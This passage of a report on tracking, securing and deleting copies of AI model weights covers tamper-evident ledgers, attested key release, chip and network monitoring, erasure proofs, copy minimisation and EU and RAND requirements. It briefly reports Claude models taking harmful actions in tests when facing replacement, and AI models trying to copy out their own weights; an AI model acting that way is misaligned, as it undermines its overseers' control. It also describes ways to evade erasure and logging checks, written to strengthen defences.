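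A dishonest developer could still keep two complete logs, each of which would pass every check, and show one to a regulator and the other to a cloud partner. This is called a split-view attack. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) studies how readers of a log can catch it by comparing what they have received. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes that a second log record every root of the first. A monitor then recomputes those roots from the first log's entries and looks for any that don't match. The operator of the second log can't invent a false root, because each one carries the first operator's signature.

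Witnesses can also sign a root before anyone relies on it. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes an extension to one of Google's log servers that attaches the witnesses' joint signature to each new root. Having witnesses sign every entry instead could require too much communication on a busy log.

Receipts would help track copies that move between organisations. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a design for smart devices in which a device sends the hash of each log entry to an outside notary and the full entry to the other party involved. The notary publishes a root for each period, such as an hour, and gives the other party a receipt on request. If a cloud partner insisted on a receipt for every set of weights it accepted, the developer could not later remove the transfer from its ledger unnoticed.

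### Copying that leaves no entry

These methods protect an entry after it is made, but they don't show that it was true or that every event was recorded. When staff investigated the discrepancies in the example, they found that there had been 765 creations and 693 destructions, a total of 1,458 events. A tamper-evident log of the 1,450 recorded events would have passed every test despite the eight missing. Numbering the entries would reveal a deleted entry, but not an event that was never entered.

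Such gaps are common in ordinary computing and can occur without any dishonesty. A storage system can take a snapshot of a whole disk without opening any of its files, so a log of file access won't record the snapshot. An administrator repairing a server may be able to read its disks directly, and the only record may be that a maintenance session took place. An engineer may write a new evaluation tool and forget to connect it to the ledger.

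The order in which software copies the weights and writes the ledger entry also matters. If it copies first, a crash between the two steps leaves a copy that the ledger doesn't list. If it writes the entry first, a crash leaves an entry with no copy, which staff will notice when they check each entry.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates used to verify websites' identities. It deals with missing entries by having browsers accept a certificate only if it comes with proof that it is in a log, as *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) explains. Someone can still issue a certificate without logging it, but browsers will reject it.

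Model weights run on any suitable machine, whether or not they have been logged. A developer who wants to prevent unlogged use has to make the stored copies unusable until a log entry exists, which encryption can do.

### One key release, step by step

If a developer stores weights only in encrypted form, and a closely guarded key service releases the decryption keys only to approved machines, nobody can run a stored copy without a key from the service. The service can record each key release.

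The service needs to recognise approved machines, which it can do through confidential computing. The hardware runs a program in a protected environment that the machine's owner and operating system can't read, and it produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software and configuration it is running. The protected environment is often a confidential virtual machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for serving models this way, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives a more detailed sequence for its own chips. Together they suggest the following steps for starting one replica:

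1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts that key with a second key, which stays in the key service. It also gives the service a list of approved software, firmware and hardware settings.
2. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads.
3. The key service sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. Its processor and accelerator then sign reports on their state, tied to the random number, and the machine sends these to the service with the public key and the encrypted data key.
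5. The service checks the signatures and compares the reports with its list. It refuses if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.
6. If everything matches, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that machine has the private key that opens it.
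7. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, loads them into the accelerator and starts answering requests.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs a key. If the service writes the log entry before it sends the key, every key release leaves a record, even if the machine then crashes.

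Cloud companies already sell parts of this system. Microsoft's version for its Azure cloud checks a machine's attestation against the customer's key release policy. It can't release keys to machines that lack confidential-computing hardware, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*.

### What a count of releases shows

A developer can balance key releases much as it balances copies:

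$$\text{machines holding readable weights} = \text{opening number} + \text{releases} - \text{confirmed shutdowns}$$

The hypothetical service in the earlier census runs 500 replicas and restarts each one weekly, so it needs 26,000 key releases a year. If the key service logs 26,010 releases and the software that manages the replicas records 26,000 starts, staff have ten releases to explain. They can look up which machine received each key and when.

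An encrypted file still counts as a copy while a key to it exists, but losing track of one, such as a forgotten cache on a serving machine, is less serious than losing track of an unencrypted copy. The accountant can then concentrate on a few keys and a list of their releases, and spend less effort searching disks.

If one data key decrypts all 500 caches in the census, a leak of that key exposes all of them. A developer could limit the damage by using a different key at each site. The log would then also record which site's files each released key could decrypt.

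One key release can produce more than one readable copy of the weights. An approved machine may hold them in its main memory and its accelerators at once, and it can decrypt the file again while it has the key. The log shows how many machines the developer has trusted with readable weights. The program running on each machine determines whether the weights stay there.

### What the count takes for granted

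A cloud provider's built-in key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone who took over the developer's administrator account could change the release policy. The log would then show every key released under the new policy as authorised. The developer should therefore also log policy changes and send those records to an outside witness.

Running the key service on the developer's own machines reduces dependence on the cloud account, but the developer then has to build a secure service and check attestations correctly, and both are difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the keys never leave it. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This is hard where the environment has no permanent storage, because a key held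 only in memory disappears when the machine stops.

Attestation also depends on the secrecy of a private signing key inside the hardware. Someone who stole this key could pass off an ordinary computer as an approved one, and the release log would look normal.

Once the weights are loaded, they must not be readable from outside. An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe, so people have to audit the source code for ways the weights could get out and check that the running program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that gives the same result every time, so that each party can build the program and compare results. The same program can load many models, so the list of approved program versions can stay short.

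Finally, key accounting covers only copies that the developer encrypted. The reference design starts with a finished model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups could defeat its protection. If the original weights remain readable on the training cluster, a thief can take them without contacting the key service. The developer can destroy the readable originals after encrypting them, or train the model inside protected hardware.

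### Confidential computing on AI accelerators

NVIDIA's H100 accelerators brought confidential computing into commercial use for AI, and its newer Blackwell chips extend it to groups of linked accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with H100s. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that serves models with confidential computing, and Anthropic has said that it is researching and building such systems, partly to protect its weights. But most models still run without this protection, according to Jain and colleagues, who estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

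More recent measurements suggest the performance overhead can be much lower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tests a faster Blackwell chip.

| Study | Accelerator | Job | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
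| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving on one accelerator, tuned software | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving on four accelerators, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving on eight accelerators, tuned software | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving with unmodified software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |
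| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving | 13–27% |

Although their numbers differ, both studies found that calculation inside the accelerator runs at nearly full speed and that the delay comes from moving encrypted data between chips. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one kind of serving by changing a single setting. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential-computing companies, and many of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. But *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, also found less than 1 per cent of added delay for a model with 32 billion parameters and long inputs.

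Start-up time matters more for key accounting, because every restart requires releasing the key and loading the model again. Yin and Wang's protected machine took 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters using the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds using one they designed. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or start-up takes.

On the B300 system, a customer could use attestation to verify the processor and the accelerators, but not yet the software or routing of the switches that connect them, which the cloud provider controls. Jain and colleagues also warn that someone with physical access to an accelerator could recover weights from its memory even with confidential computing, which restricts access to that memory but doesn't encrypt it.

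### Chips that record the weights they hold

A regulator or foreign government may not trust the developer's key service. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having the chips keep a record for inspectors.

At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause it and compute a hash of the weights in its memory, usually one shard of a model. The times have to be random, or the owner could swap in other weights just before each recording. The chip would either keep the hash where its owner couldn't change it, or sign the hash and send it to a server that the inspectors trusted. The weights themselves would go into the owner's storage. (A ledger would have to list these saved shards too.)

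Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. Both sides would then check the transcript without the inspectors seeing the weights or training data.

The number of chips to inspect depends on the share $q$ that took part in the training, the average number of recordings a day $f$, and the length of the period $T$ in days. For a probability $p$ of finding at least one chip with a relevant hash, a simplified version of Shavit's formula is

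$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - q\,(1 - e^{-fT})\right)}$$

Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for a forbidden training run lasting 30 days. If each chip records a hash every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those 4,000 will record at least one during the run. Inspectors who check 60 of the owner's chips then have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run.

The method is much worse at finding copies. If the owner instead ran one unregistered replica on eight chips for the same month, inspectors would have to check more than 26,000 chips, over a quarter of the total, for the same chance of finding it. They would also miss any copy on a disk or on a chip they didn't know about. Shavit was trying to detect forbidden training rather than count copies, and he acknowledged that people could copy the finished weights undetectably afterwards.

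The proposal also left open how the built-in software would identify what to record. This is difficult because different programs put weights in different parts of a chip's memory, and the same chips run other work, such as climate models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives recording weights on chips a medium feasibility rating and estimates that it is one to five years away. It predicts some benefit even from existing chips.

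### Records that don't depend on the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of missing entries. It describes chips that would sign certificates for the work they do, such as training a particular model on particular data. The certificates have to be complete as well as authentic, so that an owner can't delete one or avoid creating it. Baker and colleagues think this may be possible if a chip can run only approved system software, which would issue a certificate each time the chip does such work.

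Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. Owners usually can't patch a flaw in the hardware itself, so they might have to replace millions of chips. A developer guarding against thieves might accept that risk, but a government checking on a rival probably would not. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider devices outside the chips, as well as interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

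*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 accelerator to check whether the chip is running the workload its owner declared. This method might expose training disguised as serving, but it is unlikely to show which copy of the weights was loaded.

Network taps could provide a more useful record for tracking weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and give inspectors only the hashes. The owner would keep the traffic and have to produce any part that inspectors later requested, in a facility that would check it without revealing it to them. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance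 of finding at least one.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. An optical splitter sends the owner the same hashes that the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also rewrites the headers and timing of messages, because somebody could hide data in them.

A network tap can produce a more complete log than the developer's own software, because it captures traffic without anyone having to remember to record it. It also strengthens the accounting of outbound data, since the developer can't later change its account of what it sent. Like any network counter, a tap misses unknown connections and hand-carried drives, so guards and inspections are still necessary. It also misses copying inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but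 an owner might have to store an enormous amount of traffic.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests a rule that such a system might enforce. Developers would have to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment, such as a signed hash, for every checkpoint during and after training. The body would then have its own record of the developer's versions, and the developer could not later substitute one checkpoint for another. The body would still not know how many copies of each checkpoint existed.

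## Deleting copies and keeping their number small

Each "destroyed" entry in the ledger lowers the expected number of copies by one. If the deletion failed, or somebody kept the copy and made the entry anyway, a working copy of the weights drops out of the accounts and staff stop checking on it. A false entry has the same effect as a nuclear operator recording waste that doesn't exist so that the books match the stock left after a theft.

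The earlier reconciliation covered a month with 690 recorded destructions. If one deletion in a hundred failed unnoticed, that would leave about seven unregistered copies each month, or about 83 a year. A developer therefore needs evidence that copies recorded as destroyed are gone, and the evidence it can get depends on how staff delete them.

### Deleting, overwriting and destroying drives

Ordinary file deletion removes only the file system's references to the data, so the weights stay on the drive until something else overwrites them. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) points out that basic forensic tools can recover the file in full after such a deletion.

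The usual American reference on deleting data more thoroughly is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) came out in September 2025 and replaced one from 2014. The draft that NIST released for comment in July 2025 divides the methods into three grades. "Clearing" a drive replaces the data everywhere a user can reach, so that no one can recover it by reading the drive in the normal way. "Purging" makes the data unrecoverable even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. "Destroying" gives the same protection but leaves the drive unusable.

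Overwriting a solid-state drive often achieves only the lowest grade, because the drive moves data around internally to spread the wear. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900 GB. Old data may survive in the other 124 GB. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* reports that overwriting a solid-state drive can leave between 4 and 75 per cent of the data intact.

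A 4 per cent remnant of a model is useless by itself, but a serving fleet has hundreds of drives holding the same file. Suppose a developer discards 100 of them, and each keeps a different random 4 per cent of the weights. The share that someone could recover from all 100 together is

$$1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 0.98$$

Real remnants wouldn't be this evenly scattered, but staff shouldn't judge drives one at a time when they all held the same model.

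Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against overwriting a drive several times because it adds very little protection. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes. Each pass is also slow. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* gives 1.2 hours for one pass over 500 GB, and at that speed a single drive would need more than 33 hours to overwrite a 14 TB checkpoint once.

Many drives have their own erase commands, which can reach the spare areas, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. These commands also typically erase the whole drive, which is awkward for a developer who wants to delete one old checkpoint and keep the others.

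Physical destruction removes the need for that trust, but some familiar methods no longer work well. Chandramouli and Hibbard would use shredding only for the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive can hold so much. Demagnetising a solid-state drive is unlikely to erase anything. Burning or melting a drive still works, but a developer can do this only to drives it owns.

Replicas are easier to destroy than stored files because ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A confirmed shutdown is good evidence that the replica is gone, but not that the cached file on the same machine has been deleted.

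### Destroying the key

If the weights were encrypted before being written to the drive, staff can destroy the key and leave the file where it is. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. It typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the file. It may be the only way to purge cloud storage, because the customer can't get at the physical drives.

Cryptographic erase fails if a copy of the key survives. Staff have to find backups of the key and any copies that third parties hold, and deal with running machines that received the key from a key service. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against using the method on a drive that held unencrypted sensitive data before encryption was turned on. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* adds that poor key management and remnants in caches can defeat it even when the encryption is strong.

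RAND expected the size of model weights to make theft easier to detect. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and fits on a scrap of paper, so it is hard to track. Erasing a key is easier than erasing the weights it encrypts, but this helps only if the key never leaves well-guarded hardware.

Key destruction also works on copies that the developer can't find. If a forgotten backup, an old snapshot and a stolen file all depend on one key that nobody else has, destroying that key makes all three useless. To delete checkpoints one at a time, though, the developer needs a separate key for each.

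| Method | What may remain | Evidence for the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | All the data, until something overwrites them | Only that the file name has gone |
| Overwriting | Data in parts of the drive the user can't reach | The tool's completion report |
| The drive's own erase command | Nothing, if the manufacturer implemented it correctly | The drive's status report |
| Destroying the key | The encrypted data and any forgotten copy of the key | A complete record of where the key has been |
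| Burning or melting the drive | Nothing | The drive's serial number, its remains and a witness |

### Certificates of destruction

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device, listing its serial number, the method and tool used, and the person who checked the result. They distinguish verification, which checks whether the process finished without errors, from validation, which checks whether the process was good enough to remove the data. Demagnetising a solid-state drive could pass verification but would fail validation.

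They see no need to sample a drive's contents afterwards unless the organisation requires it. That seems reasonable for office laptops, but a developer worried about insiders might want a second person to read back part of the drive, since an employee who kept a copy could also falsify the completion report.

A single copy in the ledger may need several certificates, because certificates cover drives and a checkpoint with a thousand shards may be spread over many of them. Staff need evidence for all of those drives before they close the entry. Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn that if an organisation loses track of devices earlier in their lives, its certificates show only that particular devices were sanitised. There may be other drives that have no certificate.

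### Proofs of secure erasure

An outsider may not trust the developer's certificates at all. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a test that doesn't depend on them, called a proof of secure erasure. An inspector has a device of known memory size fill that memory with fresh random data, and then checks that the data are there. If the device has capacity $C$ and demonstrably holds an amount $R$ of fresh data, then

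$$\text{old data remaining} \le C - R$$

This balance works because a device can't store more than its capacity, just as a uranium balance works because a plant can't create uranium. The data written to the device must be random, or the device could compress them and keep the weights in the space it saved.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces these protocols to one that Perito and Tsudik published in 2010. The inspector sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device must compute a keyed hash of all of it. The key is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device has to store everything before it can begin the calculation.

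One of the protocols by Bursuc and colleagues instead has the inspector ask for randomly chosen blocks and time each answer. A device that has reserved a share $\varepsilon$ of its memory for old data will be missing that share of the blocks. Ignoring lucky guesses, its chance of answering $r$ requests correctly is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^r$$

Suppose a server with 8 TB of storage contains a hidden 0.5 TB copy of the trillion-parameter model. The server is then missing 6.25 per cent of the blocks, and 108 requests cut its chance of passing to below one in a thousand.

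A protocol that provably erases most of a device's memory can still leave room for a copy of the weights. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example with 71 timed rounds on an 8 KB device, where the guarantee covers 90 per cent of the memory. On the 8 TB server, the same percentage would leave 800 GB outside the guarantee, more than enough for the 4-bit copy. One of the older protocols can provably erase only a thirty-second of the memory.

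A device can also cheat by having a second machine, a helper, store the random data and supply the answers. Most earlier protocols therefore require the inspector to cut off all the device's communications, for example with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues designed protocols that work without this isolation, provided the helper is far enough away that its answers arrive late. In a data centre, however, the helper may be in the next rack, and it could send a block from its memory faster than the tested server could read one from its own drive. The inspector would probably still have to disconnect the server from the network.

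Gil-Pons and colleagues ran the first comparative tests of seven such protocols on real devices, but these were three microcontrollers with 138 to 440 KB of memory, and the slower runs took several seconds. The 8 TB server has about 18 million times as much storage as the largest of them. Sending it 8 TB of random data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would alone take an hour and 47 minutes, which is tolerable when a machine leaves service but not for each of 690 deletions a month. A protocol that generates the data on the device from a short seed avoids the transfer. One of these erases the whole memory and has a formal proof, but its running time grows with the square of the memory, so it would be far too slow for the server.

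For accelerators, the closest work is a test described in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). The chip hashes data, and how quickly it returns the result indicates whether the data were in its own memory or somewhere slower. An erasure proof would need a similar check, but Monfared and colleagues offer their measurements as rough indicators of use, not as proofs.

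Even a perfect proof would apply only to the storage that the inspector knows about. It would miss an undeclared second drive, and old data could also remain in the spare area of a solid-state drive. Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish their protocols from tools that protect against forensic recovery. A dishonest owner could also send the weights to another machine before the test.

### At least three copies, but never at most three

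Storage customers have the opposite worry, that a company they pay to keep three copies of a file is keeping only one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof in NuLink* (2024) describes how a provider on a storage network could do this by posing as several providers while storing the data once.

A proof of replication is meant to prevent a storage provider from keeping fewer copies of a file than it promised. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) explains that some schemes use slow encodings and timed checks. The provider encodes each copy differently, and the customer later asks for pieces of each at short notice. A provider that had kept only one copy wouldn't have time to encode the others again.

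The storage network Filecoin uses this method. According to *Safecloud* (2026), the encoding takes tens of minutes for each unit of storage. That paper promotes a rival method that uses fewer resources, but concedes that the rival's check doesn't prove the same thing.

A developer could use a proof of replication to convince a regulator that both its archive copies exist, but not that they are the only copies. Anyone with an extra copy can leave it out of the test without changing the answers.

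A deletion certificate for ordinary data can show only that the holder deleted one copy, because the holder may have kept another, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) makes the same point about servers, which can always copy an encrypted file without being detected. In theory, quantum data are the exception, because they generally can't be copied. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) shows how a recipient could prove that they had given up any chance of reading the data.

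A holder can give evidence of having at least a certain number of copies, but cannot prove, with ordinary digital data, that there are no more. A proof of erasure does set an upper limit, but only for the devices tested and only at the time of the test. An inspector might extend the proof to every device in a sealed building after checking the capacity of each one, but could not extend it to undeclared storage.

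### Making fewer copies

A developer can't prove that it has only a few copies, so its best course is to make few copies and restrict where they can be. Staff can keep the weights in one or two central stores and block copying to laptops. They can also delete most training checkpoints soon after making them, and load models only on machines that need them.

AI developers can also stop giving weight files to people who only need the model's answers. RAND suggests giving them copy-resistant interfaces instead. An evaluation team, for example, can send its test questions to a shared replica. Researchers who study the weights themselves need more access, but some could run approved calculations on a secure server and take away only the results.

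In the earlier census of a trillion-parameter model, 1,848 copies remained after training. Keeping one periodic checkpoint in ten would cut 720 of these to 72. That alone removes 80 per cent of the stored data but only 35 per cent of the copies. The table adds some other plausible reductions:

| Copies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic checkpoints | 720 | 72 | Keep one in ten |
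| Evaluation | 90 | 1 | Send questions to a shared replica |
| Fine-tuned versions | 30 | 5 | Keep only those in use |
| Converted files | 6 | 2 | Delete unused formats |
| Serving replicas | 500 | 500 | None, because the traffic needs them |
| Caches on serving machines | 500 | 0 | Load from central storage at each start |
| Archive | 2 | 2 | None |
| **Total** | **1,848** | **582** | |

Replicas now make up 86 per cent of the copies. The developer could shut some of them down at night, but it can't go far below 500 at busy times without turning customers away.

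The other 82 copies are in far fewer places, so there is less to guard and scan. Scan results are also easier to interpret. If nobody may keep weights outside the central stores and the serving machines, any copy found elsewhere breaks the rules, and staff needn't work out whether a team had a good reason for it.

None of this shows whether anyone copied the weights earlier. A thief could have taken them from any of the other 1,266 copies before the developer deleted those, and the deletion would not remove the thief's copy. It might even destroy useful evidence, such as the drive's records of when somebody last read the file. Staff should save those records first, along with a hash of each checkpoint so that later scans can recognise a stray copy.

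### What fewer copies cost

Recovering from most hardware failures takes only the latest checkpoint, so deleting older ones doesn't slow it down. The older ones matter when staff discover a problem late, such as corrupted data that has been degrading the model for days. If they kept a checkpoint from every three hours, they can go back to a point 1.5 hours before the fault on average. If they kept only one in ten of those checkpoints, the average is 15 hours. On a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, repeating the extra 13.5 hours of work would take 135,000 accelerator-hours. A compromise is to keep every checkpoint for a week and thin them out after that.

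Deleting checkpoints also limits what people can learn about the model later. Researchers may want to use them to find out when in training an ability appeared. Inspectors may want them too, since Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs depends on the owner producing weights that match the recorded hashes, so keeping only the hash of a deleted checkpoint isn't enough.

If the caches were removed, each of the 26,000 restarts a year would pull 1 TB from central storage, which would slow the start. A theft would also be harder to notice among so many legitimate transfers the size of a complete copy. Encrypting the caches may be better than removing them if the developer controls the keys well.

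The regular backups that RAND recommends pull in the other direction from minimisation. Suppose each archive site has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its copy by accident and a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen, and that the sites are independent. For $n$ sites, the chance of losing every copy is $0.01^n$ and the chance of at least one theft is $1 - 0.99^n$:

| Archive copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance of at least one theft |
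|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

On these figures, a second copy is easy to justify but a third is not. In practice the sites are never fully independent, because the same administrator or faulty script might erase both copies.

### Keeping retired models

In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep models' weights after withdrawing the models from service. The promise covers every model the company has publicly released and every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, and it lasts for at least as long as Anthropic exists.

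Anthropic's reasons include that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and the company hopes that a gentler retirement process will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. *Model deprecations*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, repeats the commitment and the hope of making past models publicly available again.

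Keeping retired models means that their entries in the accounts stay open indefinitely and the archive only grows. But it adds few copies. Ten retired models with two archive copies each would add 20, compared with 500 replicas for one popular model in service. The archive also needs only the weights, not the full training checkpoint.

Keeping a retired model available to users takes many more copies than archiving it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its Claude app and, on request, to API customers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it can't do this for every model because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

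Claude Opus 3 dates from March 2024, and a thief would gain little from it now that much stronger models are available. Later models may still be worth stealing when they retire, so their archives could need strong protection for decades. If the developer encrypts an archive, it also has to preserve the keys for that long, because losing every copy of a key would erase the model just as deliberately destroying the key would.

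## What rules and laboratories require of a weight inventory

European Union law may also give developers a legal reason to keep a ledger of weights, in addition to their own reasons. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to do this.

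### The EU's registry of locations

The security appendix of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the objective of "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". To meet it, developers are to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models. The Code doesn't define "unreleased", but its security commitments last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so those commitments presumably cover models that customers use through an API.

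The registry is narrower than the objective, because a developer could list every location correctly and still not know how many copies it has. In the earlier census of a trillion-parameter model, all 720 periodic checkpoints might be in one storage system and need only one entry, while the 500 caches on serving machines would need 500. If an engineer saved an extra copy in the checkpoints' storage system, the registry would not change.

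The registry also covers only stored weights, so replicas in use would probably not need their own entries. Under the Code's separate measures for weights in use, developers should decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and should use confidential computing where appropriate.

Other measures would catch some unregistered copies. Developers should set up alerts for weights being copied to devices they don't manage, and should regularly inspect their data centres for unauthorised people and equipment. Neither would reveal a forgotten copy on one of the company's own servers. Developers must recheck at least every six months which people and programs may access the weights, but the Code doesn't say how often they must check the registry against the copies stored on their disks.

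### What legal force the registry has

The Code is voluntary. A company may show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

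A signatory can also replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. A developer might argue that encrypting every stored copy and accounting for every key release is enough, although the objective refers to copies rather than keys.

The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, demanding access to a model and recalling it, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the rules for the most advanced models. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ training calculations, above which the Act presumes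 that a model is covered.

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. It also means a model's registry entry can become optional while the developer still has the model archived.

Each signatory chooses which attackers to defend against, but must include insiders and a standard outside group. Samwald and colleagues describe that group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They also count AI models that try to copy out their own weights as insiders.

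### RAND's controls and the SL5 draft

SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels, is meant to stop similar attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats, covering 31 of the more feasible kinds of attack. A developer should be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months.

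RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. One control in that catalogue, Information Location, requires an organisation to document where it stores and processes designated information, who has access to those systems, and any change of location. A developer that applied this control to weights would produce a record much like the EU's registry. Either record would be much shorter if the developer first centralised its storage, as RAND's 2024 study recommended.

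The inventory in RAND's separate list of weight controls covers only production models. It would leave out the 720 training checkpoints in the census and any fine-tuned versions that were never put into service. The same list recommends regularly verifying the integrity of the weights, which would check the registered copies but would not find unregistered ones.

SL5 is meant to withstand a far stronger attacker: about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, contains several elements of nuclear accounting besides the bandwidth limits and encrypted drives already described:

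- Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest level of clearance. The draft suggests splitting a cryptographic secret between them so that neither can act alone. Each organisation decides which operations need this approval.
- At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is in the protected zone. Visitors need a continuous escort, and staff log what they do.
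- Developers must keep checking their hardware's attestations and record the results in a tamper-evident log.
- Developers must test whether someone could take data out, at intervals that each organisation sets.

The draft requires an inventory of suppliers but not of weight copies. The omission may be temporary, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect most controls from existing high-security standards to apply as well, and those controls may require a record of where information is stored.

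Under the draft, each organisation also sets the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection, whereas regulators set the nuclear categories.

### What developers publish

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't mean that they endorse all of it or that their companies meet the standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the group behind the draft, says that current best practice falls short of SL5. The group thinks the industry will probably still fall short when AI systems reach the point of automating AI research.

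Published security policies are hard to compare. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that leading developers differ in how they assess their models, when they add protection and which controls they intend to use. Together, the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to at least six different standards and guides. Other companies have published less about their security.

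Anthropic's published accounts of its access approvals, bandwidth limits and model inventory give no number of copies and don't describe anyone reconciling one.

No developer is publicly known to count every copy of its weights and compare the result with a ledger. This is only weak evidence that none does, because a list of where a company keeps its weights would help a thief. The EU Code also allows signatories that publish summaries of their reports to leave out details that would weaken their security.

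### Who checks the ledger

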